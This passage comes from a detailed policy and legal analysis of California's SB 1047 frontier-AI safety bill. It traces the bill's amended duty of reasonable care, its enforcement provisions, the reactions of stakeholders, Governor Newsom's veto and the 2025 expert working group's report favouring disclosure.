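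One change in wording narrowed the ban. The June text referred to the risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the enrolled bill changed "can" to "will". The old wording could have covered a model with a dangerous ability even behind strong safeguards, because the model would still have the ability. The new wording gives more weight to the safeguards and to the chance that anyone would try to get past them.

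Another change broadened the restriction. In July, Foley & Lardner noted that the restriction did not mention private use, which left unclear how it affected companies that used models in-house. The ban in the enrolled bill covered any use "not exclusively related to" training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used a dangerous model only in-house, to write its own software, would have broken the law.

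### How a court would judge care

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
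- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm

Under earlier drafts, the Frontier Model Division was to use nearly the same considerations in writing model jury instructions, so the bill already partly met Anthropic's request that courts look at the quality of a plan. The amendments moved the considerations into the statute and applied them to every dispute about care under section 22603, including disputes that arose before any harm.

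The third consideration is the old question of industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand could cite a tug line that had supplied radios while others had not. But only a handful of companies would have trained covered models, and their protocols would have been the first of their kind, so a few weak plans could have become the custom. The first consideration, the quality of the protocol itself, limits this problem because a protocol can be as good as everyone else's and still be poor. However, the bill gave no measure of quality beyond a duty to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST.

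The list omits the two sides of Hand's formula, the cost of a precaution and the size of the expected loss. The section did not stop a jury from considering them, since it did not say the four considerations were the only ones. A jury that followed the ordinary California rule would still have expected more care where more lives were at stake.

### Material enabling

Earlier drafts covered harms that a model "caused or enabled". Taken literally, "enabled" could include very slight help, such as correcting the grammar in a terrorist's notes. The enrolled bill mostly used "materially enabled", and it excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had neither caused nor materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a malicious person who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. He said the developer would not be responsible if access to its model did not help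 and the person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

The *Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether the developer's conduct was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. That test can lead to a different result from the bill's word "materially". Suppose a group makes a weapon for an attack in six months with the model and would have needed twelve months without it. The model was not a but-for cause of the attack, but many people would call its help material. The bill did not define "materially", so a court would have had to choose between the two readings.

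The August amendments narrowed a related exclusion from all publicly accessible information to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Calvin explained that if an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers led to the release of a biological weapon, the exclusion would no longer protect the developer, even though every paper was public.

The drafters did not add "materially" to every clause. A developer's testing procedure still had to evaluate the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. Read literally, the bill required developers to test for smaller contributions to critical harm than they had to prevent.

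### Could the state still sue before a catastrophe?

The amendments also moved three of the Frontier Model Division's jobs to the state's existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing non-binding safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), developers would submit their safety measures to the attorney general instead of the division. The enrolled bill also required them to publish the protocol. They could redact it to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, but the attorney general could ask for the full text.

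A signed statement of compliance replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury. The company's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it, and Calvin noted that the existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply. The statement would also have had to assess the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent a critical harm.

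The amendments limited civil penalties for breaches of the safety duties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty remained 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue companies "for negligent safety practices before a catastrophic event has occurred", but could ask a company to stop an operation that the attorney general found dangerous. This is mostly right about penalties but wrong about lawsuits. Section 22606(a) let the attorney general bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and listed what the state could recover. The condition about harm appears only in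 the item on penalties. It does not appear in the separate item on "injunctive or declaratory relief", which means a court order to do or stop doing something, or a ruling on what the law requires.

The attorney general could therefore have gone to court before anyone was hurt and asked a judge to order a company to fix its protocol or stop using a model. Even without a catastrophe, a single injury caused by a violation would have been enough for penalties, and so would an imminent threat. Anthropic told Newsom that the attorney general kept "broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief", including before any harm, and that this was still a possible route to overreach, though much narrower than the earlier powers.

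The August text was broader than the earlier drafts on court orders. Those drafts allowed penalties without harm but court orders only after harm or in the face of imminent danger, and the amendments reversed the two conditions. Calvin presented this as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable". Mass death would clearly be irreparable, so the attorney general's difficulty would have been proving that the threat was real.

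### One test result under three standards

A hypothetical developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model more capable than any before it. It asks 40 biology graduates to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen on paper. The half who use only the internet get 4 of the 10 steps right on average, and the half who also use the model get 5. With so few people, the true gain could be anything from nothing to two steps, and nobody knows how much an extra step raises the chance of a real attack. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, but one tester gets around the refusals after two days.

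Under the February text, the company must decide before training whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It cannot, because it has no stronger model with a positive determination to compare with. It therefore puts the safeguards in place, gives the state a copy of its protocol and trains the model. After testing, it could still claim the determination, but only by certifying to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that it could exclude the danger. An honest company would not certify that after these results. It could still release the model, subject to the safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. "Reasonably exclude", the strictest phrase in the bill's history, therefore determined only which duties the company had.

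Under the June and July text, the company has no exemption to claim. Before training, it gives the division a protocol stating which results would be enough for reasonable assurance. Suppose the protocol requires the company to rule out a gain of more than one step. The average gain is one step, but the uncertainty range extends to two steps, so the company has not met its own test. It can repeat the study with several hundred people, strengthen the refusals until testers stop getting past them, or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $20 million even though nobody has been hurt. The state would have to prove only that the company lacked the assurance its protocol called for, not that the model was dangerous.

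Under the enrolled bill, before training, the company publishes a protocol describing how it will test the model, but the protocol need not set a passing result. Before release, the company assesses the model, records the tests and takes reasonable care over its safeguards. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have released the model with those refusals after those results. The company could point to rivals that had released models after similar findings. The state could point to the tester who needed only two days.

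Hand's formula would not settle the question for a jury, because the study cannot show how much the model raises the chance of an attack. The size of the possible loss would still count against the company. If an attack could do $100 billion of harm, spending $50 million on further testing and better safeguards would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points.

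The timing also changes, because the company has up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general its signed statement, including its assessment of the possible harm. The public could therefore have the model before the state learns of the uncertain result. To win an injunction at that point, the state has to prove carelessness or an unreasonable risk. After an attack, it could seek the $20 million penalty and damages.

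Every version would have banned the release of a clearly dangerous model, so the change in standard matters mainly in borderline cases like this one.

### What the bill added to negligence law

Supporters presented the new standard as a restatement of existing law. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, developers are already liable in tort for failing to take reasonable care, and the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law". Anthropic likewise told Newsom that the bill "clarifies existing tort law". They were right about the standard itself. Section 1714 already requires ordinary care of everyone, and a jury could already consider a company's plans, whether it had followed them and what its competitors did. The bill also left every existing duty and remedy in place.

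On one point, "clarifies" understates what the bill would have done. A developer sued for negligence after a terrorist attack could argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from the terrorist, and a California court might agree. The bill would have ruled out that argument, at least in a suit by the attorney general, by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent harms that a model materially enables. Anthropic used its laptop comparison to argue for this duty, which suggests that the company did not consider the matter settled.

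The written plan was also new. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to work out after the accident what the company had intended to do, usually from its internal documents. Under the bill, the plan would have existed before training, the public could have read most of it, and breaking it would have been a violation in itself. Companies could have responded by promising little, so the bill required commitments specific enough for an outsider to check and made the quality of the plan relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care.

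The bill let the state sue without waiting for a victim, but it gave victims no new rights, except that employees could seek court orders against retaliation. Injured people would still have sued under ordinary negligence law, where they might have used a violation of the bill to raise a presumption of negligence. The presumption would have helped little with the care duty, because proving that a developer failed to take reasonable care under the statute is the same as proving negligence. It would have been more useful with the concrete rules, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

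The enrolled bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The June text had required an auditor's certificate before release, but only from 2028. The enrolled bill dropped the certificate, so an auditor could criticise a developer but not block a release. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Because the audit covered every requirement in section 22603, the auditor would have had to assess whether the company was taking reasonable care, which is normally a question for a jury. Anthropic feared that the ambiguity of this standard could distract auditors from the core safety questions. The agency's first regulations were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors might have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

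The bill also limited companies' ability to escape liability through contracts or corporate structure. Any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to the model, would have been void. If a group of companies had purposely and unreasonably structured itself to limit its liability, and this would have frustrated recovery, a court would have had to hold the affiliates jointly liable as far as the law allowed.

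## August and September 2024: the reaction and the veto

The August amendments mostly won Anthropic over to SB 1047, but most of the bill's other critics did not change their positions. Although Wiener had softened the safety standard and the enforcement, the bill would still have been a state law that imposed duties on developers based on the size of their models, and most opponents objected to at least one of those features.

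### Anthropic's qualified support

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version his company had requested. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He expected compliance to be feasible, and the amendments had greatly reduced his concern that the bill would hinder innovation.

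Amodei listed three benefits of the bill. It would make every large developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, when some companies still had no plan and others were vague about theirs. It would push companies to invest in the young science of measuring and reducing AI risk. The third benefit was "deterrence of downstream harms through clarifying the standard of care", where downstream harms are those that other people cause with a company's model. He argued that the bill would make clear that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and would tie their liability to the quality of their plans.

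This kind of deterrence works through a company's own lawyers, who would have had to warn managers that the state could sue over a terrorist's use of a model. That warning would have given managers a stronger reason to pay for another month of testing. Anthropic valued the care standard because it made a developer's exposure to lawsuits clearer, and much of the industry disliked the bill for the same reason.

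In his letter, Amodei welcomed the end of the Frontier Model Division and the narrower powers to act before any harm occurred. He did not credit the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a phrase he used only once, when he worried about how auditors would interpret it.

Anthropic considered published safety plans essential, but Amodei also warned against relying on disclosure alone, because companies could declare very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He suggested several ways to strengthen the incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or rules on insurance. He thought detailed government rules might make sense later, perhaps in two or three years, once the field had settled practices like those in aerospace and car manufacturing.

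### OpenAI and the case for federal law

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security and the expertise is in Washington. He argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few specialists available, neither would have enough. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should concentrate on narrower problems such as biased hiring tools and deepfakes.

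Kwon did not discuss reasonable care, liability or penalties. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for safety protocols. He would have had the same objection to any state enforcing any standard, so changing the standard from assurance to care could not have satisfied him.

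Amodei had already agreed in his own letter that in theory the federal government might handle these risks best, but he did not expect Congress to act in time, since he thought serious misuse could be one to three years away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) sided with OpenAI the next day, telling Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, took a similar position but gave the amendments more credit. They and six colleagues had written to Newsom opposing the bill on 15 August, before the committee changed it. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, that Wiener had made "great improvements", and praised the new requirement that developers report publicly on their safety work. They still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill, because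 they thought AI safety was an unsolved technical problem, the tests and standards the bill depended on were underdeveloped, and there was therefore no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

That objection applies more strongly to reasonable assurance than to reasonable care, because a company can act carefully even without reliable tests. Lofgren and Eshoo did not distinguish between the two standards.

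### Objections to the new standard

Other critics did discuss the amendments. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing" that didn't address the real problems, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. He was wrong about enforcement, because the committee had removed the perjury provision and most penalties for violations that caused no harm. He had a better case on scope, since the bill still covered models based on their size and held developers responsible for some of what others did with them.

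In the same article Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked about reasonable care: "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Under the bill, a court would have decided, in a lawsuit brought by the attorney general. The Board of Frontier Models would have had no power to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, although an auditor would have had to form a view every year. Grace doubted that officials could keep up, because he thought they had taken more than 20 years to notice how much data Facebook and Google were collecting. Courts are also slow, and the models in question might have been obsolete before the first ruling on what reasonable care required of a frontier developer.

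The California Chamber of Commerce attacked the phrase most directly in its *Floor Alert* (2024), which it sent to Assembly members with a list of allied organisations. The Chamber asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate the possibility" that someone would use it to cause a critical harm. Doing so could be reasonable, because both negligence law and the bill allowed some risk, though a developer would still have had to judge how much was acceptable.

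The Chamber also compared developers to engine builders who had to guarantee that nobody would ever misuse an engine in a dangerous product and were "automatically liable" if somebody did. But the bill required no guarantee, and the state would have had to prove a violation in court. The Chamber's better example was a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data. If the dangerous ability came partly from the original model, a court would have had to decide whether the developer had materially enabled the attack.

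According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models, argued that a company could not shut down a model once anyone could download it, so requiring a shutdown capability might freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The bill applied this requirement only to models under the developer's control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted. This limit addressed the shutdown complaint but not the concern about responsibility for modified copies.

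The amendments left supporters with a weaker bill, without its dedicated agency or most of the penalties the state could have sought before any harm occurred. Wiener's office had quoted Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as wanting "legislation with real teeth". Even after the amendments, he remained on the list of supporters, and the bill's sponsors kept campaigning for it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, unexpectedly backed the bill in the last days before the Assembly vote, though he called the decision a "tough call".

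### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Fifteen members did not vote. Rivas voted for the bill despite the letter from Lofgren and Eshoo. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, whose committees had amended it, also voted for it. The Senate had to approve the Assembly's changes and did so the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to the California Legislature.

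Some sources give different vote counts. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so that count may date from the moment of passage, before the remaining members had voted. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gave 49 to 15. Both that count and the official one total 64 votes, which would fit one member changing from yes to no afterwards, as the Assembly allowed on another bill the same day. Wiener's office also gave the Senate vote as 29 to 9, one fewer yes vote than the official count.

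The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). The bill's margin was large enough in the Senate but six votes short in the Assembly. The legislature's record of the bill ends with the Senate's consideration of the veto still pending.

### The month on the governor's desk

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that industry insiders on both sides, local members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office while he decided. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office and lists more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and start-ups such as Notion among those in favour. Employees of leading AI companies also told Newsom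 that the bill's requirements were "feasible and appropriate".

The bill's opponents had more professional help. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry to defeat it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

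### What the veto message said

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) described the bill as requiring developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards and policies against catastrophic harm. He mentioned the new board but not the duty of care, the attorney general's power to sue or the audits. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and praised other bills that dealt with current risks such as deepfakes, misinformation and threats to infrastructure.

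Newsom's main objection was to the bill's scope. He wrote that the key question was whether a law should apply to models based on the cost and computation needed to develop them or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

This objection had some merit. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from smaller training runs. The state could have updated the compute threshold, but the fixed $100 million cost threshold would still have excluded a dangerous model that cost less to train. Covering smaller models would have made the bill broader, however, and many opponents already complained that it would burden start-ups. The blogger thezvi,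 in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that Newsom was in effect claiming to veto the bill because it did not go far enough, and invited readers to doubt him.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Regulating models by how they are used makes sense for some harms, since an error in a model that sorts hospital patients matters more than an error in one that writes birthday cards. But it does not work well for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help making a pathogen can ask a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use for everyday tasks.

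Newsom also overlooked that the reasonable care standard already took account of actual risk, as he wanted. It would have required much less of the developer of a harmless large model than of the developer of a dangerous one. His criticism was fairer for the bill's fixed requirements, such as the written protocol and the annual audit, which applied to every covered model regardless of its uses.

Newsom then agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He endorsed safety protocols and proactive guardrails, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their abilities are developing. His examples of the right approach were the guidance on national security risks that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was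 preparing and his own administration's analyses of threats to California's infrastructure.

The institute belonged to NIST, and the bill already required developers to consider NIST's guidance, so new findings would have changed the standard of reasonable care without a new law. Anthropic had argued that the bill would help produce the missing evidence by giving companies a reason to study their models' risks. Newsom wanted the evidence first and did not say how much would be enough. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with Fei-Fei Li and other experts on the state's next steps, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

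Newsom rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom never mentions reasonable care, reasonable assurance, negligence or liability in his veto message. His closest references are the phrase "stringent standards", which could refer to any of the bill's requirements, and the line about consequences for bad actors.

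### Did the wording matter?

One explanation for the silence is that changing the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care no longer affected the outcome. Newsom's stated reasons all concern features that the August amendments left in place, especially the use of size to decide which models the bill covered. Most opponents who wrote after the amendments also objected to things that no change of standard could fix. OpenAI wanted federal law, and Lofgren and Eshoo wanted better evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms in time to amend the bill. If that is accurate, Newsom's office never tried to negotiate the standard.

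Another explanation is that liability was the real objection and Newsom expressed it as an objection to scope. The Chamber, whose president thanked him for the veto, had made both arguments in its alert. It complained of "untenable liability risks" and said that using computing power and cost to set the bill's scope made it both too broad and too narrow. Newsom repeated the argument about scope but left out the one about liability, which would have been harder for a governor to make in public because it amounts to asking that companies not pay for disasters they could have prevented. His reference to "bad actors" also echoes the Chamber's complaint that the bill punished developers instead of the bad actors who cause harm, although the phrase is a common one.

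The reporting on lobbying fits this explanation but does not prove it. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece from a publication that supported the bill, says that Andreessen Horowitz hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist, and that the investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor close to Newsom, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. This shows that opponents had access to the governor, but not which of their arguments persuaded him. Conway also owned a stake in Anthropic, which by then leaned towards the bill, so his investments alone do not explain his opposition.

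A less cynical possibility is that Newsom heard many companies call the bill dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effect on the industry. Liability could have influenced Newsom indirectly, because fear of lawsuits was one reason the companies were alarmed.

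Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of his reasons for the veto than anything in the veto message. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which identifies frontier models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations but contains no duty of care. If he had been unwilling to accept any law based on size, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. His signature does not prove that liability decided the matter in 2024, because a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, and because he had by then received his experts' advice. But it does make it unlikely that scope was his whole objection. The weight of the duties probably mattered too, and reasonable care was one of the heaviest. It was easier to meet than the earlier standard of reasonable assurance, but developers could still have been sued for failing to meet it.

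## October 2024 to June 2025: the governor's experts recommend disclosure

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help produce the evidence he thought the bill lacked. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. In June 2025 they concluded that the state should begin by finding out what developers know and do, but they said little about the care developers owe the public.

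### The working group

*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) describes the experts' task as helping California "develop workable guardrails", with a focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Newsom also promised to keep working with the legislature on the subject in its next session.

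The three leaders and their colleagues became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) scheduled a draft for the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by the summer for both the governor and the legislature. The group could only advise, and its members wrote as individual scholars. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers.

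The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and drew praise from people who had disagreed about SB 1047. According to CalMatters (2025), Wiener called its recommendations a "thoughtful balance", and a technology trade association welcomed its review of existing laws. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that the draft's main advice to the state was to wait and see.

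The group received more than 60 comments and published its final report on 17 June. President Trump was then pushing a spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025).

### The argument for producing evidence first

Newsom had said that he wanted evidence before he would accept a safety law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is difficult, citing what an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but a government that waits for strong evidence may act too late to prevent harm.

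The group responded by broadening what it counted as evidence to include simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. Evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too young for that. The group pointed out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. On this view, legislators can act before a model has hurt anyone, though the group did not say how strong a prediction must be to justify a particular rule.

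Developers know the most about their models and keep much of that knowledge inside the company. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The developers averaged 47 percent for information about risks, but only 31 percent for measures to reduce them and 15 percent for the effects of models once people were using them. Disclosure had been improving without a California law to require it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an advocacy group that commented on the draft, cited overall averages of 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024.

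If companies have information that officials lack, the state can pass laws whose first purpose is to get companies to disclose it. The group called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that officials would rely on developers' expertise but give outsiders the means to check their claims. The group discussed four ways to do this.

Developers would publish information about their safety and security practices, their pre-release tests, the sources of their training data and how their models are used. The group expected this to cost little, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use. It thought competitors could learn little from most of it, and that companies could give the more sensitive parts to the government alone.

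Outside evaluators would then test the models. Thousands of people are willing to do this, far more than any company employs, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. But many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The group discussed a legal safe harbour for such researchers, like the protection available to people who test computer security.

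The law would protect employees who reported danger. Many existing whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that violates its own safety policy by releasing a model may not have broken any law. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, went further and urged the state to protect people who report a risk to public safety even if the company has broken neither a law nor its own policy.

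Finally, developers would have to report incidents after release, and users could report them voluntarily. Because a broad list of reportable harms could bury the important reports, the group advised starting with a narrow one and expanding it as officials learned more. It acknowledged that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as studies of adverse reactions to vaccines and drugs have found.

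The group also considered Newsom's objection to regulating models by their size. It agreed that training compute is a poor measure of risk and should not be used alone, partly because developers were getting more out of computing power spent when a model answers questions. But compute is easy to estimate before training, so it could serve as a first filter for finding developers to examine more closely. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk better, but they can't be run until the model exists, and experts did not agree on which tests to trust.

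By June, the case for acting was stronger because some companies were reporting signs of risk, not just a lack of evidence. The final report cited OpenAI's April statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both disclosures were voluntary, and they support the group's view that companies have information the public needs.

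### What the historical cases show

The first of the three long case studies the group drew on concerns the internet. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count connected machines. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. The group concluded that early design choices are hard to reverse and that governments have a limited time in which to influence them. The case is a better argument for early safety rules than for disclosure, because researchers had been publishing warnings about computer security since at least the 1970s.

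Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking may be hazardous. Lawsuits eventually revealed the companies' internal evidence, and in 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The group concluded from this history that the public needs both disclosure and independent checks, because companies can distort evidence that is already available.

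The energy industry made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. Exxon's researchers later forecast warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. The group thought this showed the value of outside risk assessment and of models that can predict harm.

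The group avoided accusing AI companies of having the tobacco industry's motives, and noted that many of them had published safety frameworks. Some commenters still thought the comparison unfair, because AI companies voluntarily disclose much more than tobacco companies did.

Three shorter examples show regulation working. California's building code limits the height of each stair to 7.5 inches, and this hasn't stopped builders from building houses. Regulators study the toxicity of pesticides and fine farmers who misuse them. The federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern type, and they now save an estimated 8,900 lives a year. In all three cases the government told people what to do, so the examples are awkward support for a policy of disclosure. The best reply is that engineers know how steep a safe staircase can be, but nobody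 could yet write an equivalent rule for a frontier model. That is a reason not to prescribe particular safeguards, but it does not rule out a general duty of care, which lets the company choose its own safeguards.

### What the group said about liability

The final report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". It describes SB 1047 as a bill aimed partly at openness about safety practices but does not assess the bill's duty of reasonable care. The only duty of care it mentions is in a Colorado law on automated decisions. It does not discuss what reasonable care would require of a frontier developer or claim that disclosure would answer that question.

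The group's remarks on liability are brief and mostly concern how to avoid lawsuits. If a legislature does nothing, the group wrote, oversight falls largely to the courts, which apply existing tort, criminal and contract law. It called litigation reactive and piecemeal. It said disclosure backed by outside checks would let companies "demonstrate compliance with best practices, potentially reducing their liability exposure", and that companies with "suspect safety practices" would be the most vulnerable to lawsuits.

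Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commented on the March draft and made a connection to negligence that the draft had not. They wrote that a company can already argue that following the group's best practices is evidence of reasonable care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, such evidence helps a defendant but does not decide the case. Published practices would also help an injured person, who could compare a developer with its rivals. A developer that published evidence of a danger and then released the model with weak safeguards would have helped to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Disclosure can therefore raise or lower a company's risk of liability, but either effect depends on whether the company owed a duty, a question the group did not address.

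Weil and Arnold wanted the draft to say more about liability. They argued that liability suits uncertain risks because legislators don't have to choose precautions in advance, and the penalty grows with the harm. They proposed rewriting two sentences. The first suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to put safety first. They wanted to add clear liability rules, since a company that never expects to pay damages has no reason to insure against them. The second claimed that outside risk assessment could have improved the incentives of energy companies. They wanted it to say instead that such assessment could have helped build the case for policies like carbon pricing.

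Both sentences appear unchanged in the final report. The group did clarify that its safe harbour covered researchers, not developers. This partly answered another of their concerns, that legislators might give companies immunity from lawsuits in return for publishing documents and submitting to tests.

### Disclosure without a duty to act

Under a pure disclosure law, a developer could report that its model helps amateurs make a pathogen and still release the model. No official could stop the release unless some other law applied.

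The group acknowledged that transparency "does not guarantee accountability or redress" and cited scholars who warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. It argued that public information still makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, advocacy groups and academics can use it. It added that the state should have a concrete plan for analysing the disclosures and basing decisions on them. Elsewhere it described disclosure as a means to accountability that is often not enough by itself.

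This reply is reasonable for harms that build up slowly. If chatbots give bad medical advice, reports will accumulate and a legislature can respond. The reply is weaker for a catastrophe, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself, and because the group recommended a plan for acting on warnings but did not write one. Weil and Arnold pointed out that the basic science of climate change had been clear for decades but had not aligned companies' incentives with the public interest. Amodei had made a similar point in 2024 when he called public disapproval a very soft incentive.

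A week after the final report, Mehta Stein and Harris (2025) argued in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that its recommendations "stop one step short of guardrails", though Newsom had asked for guardrails. They feared that legislators would read the report's silence on liability as a sign that he would veto any liability bill. Their complaint about the silence was fair, particularly since Harris had reviewed the draft. But they described SB 1047 as a way for harmed people to seek accountability, when the bill had left lawsuits over unsafe models to the attorney general. As examples of harms with sufficient evidence, they cited scams, deepfakes and discrimination, which are well documented. The governor's group had a better reason to want more evidence on engineered pathogens and loss of control, where the existing evidence was still disputed.

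### SB 53 before the report

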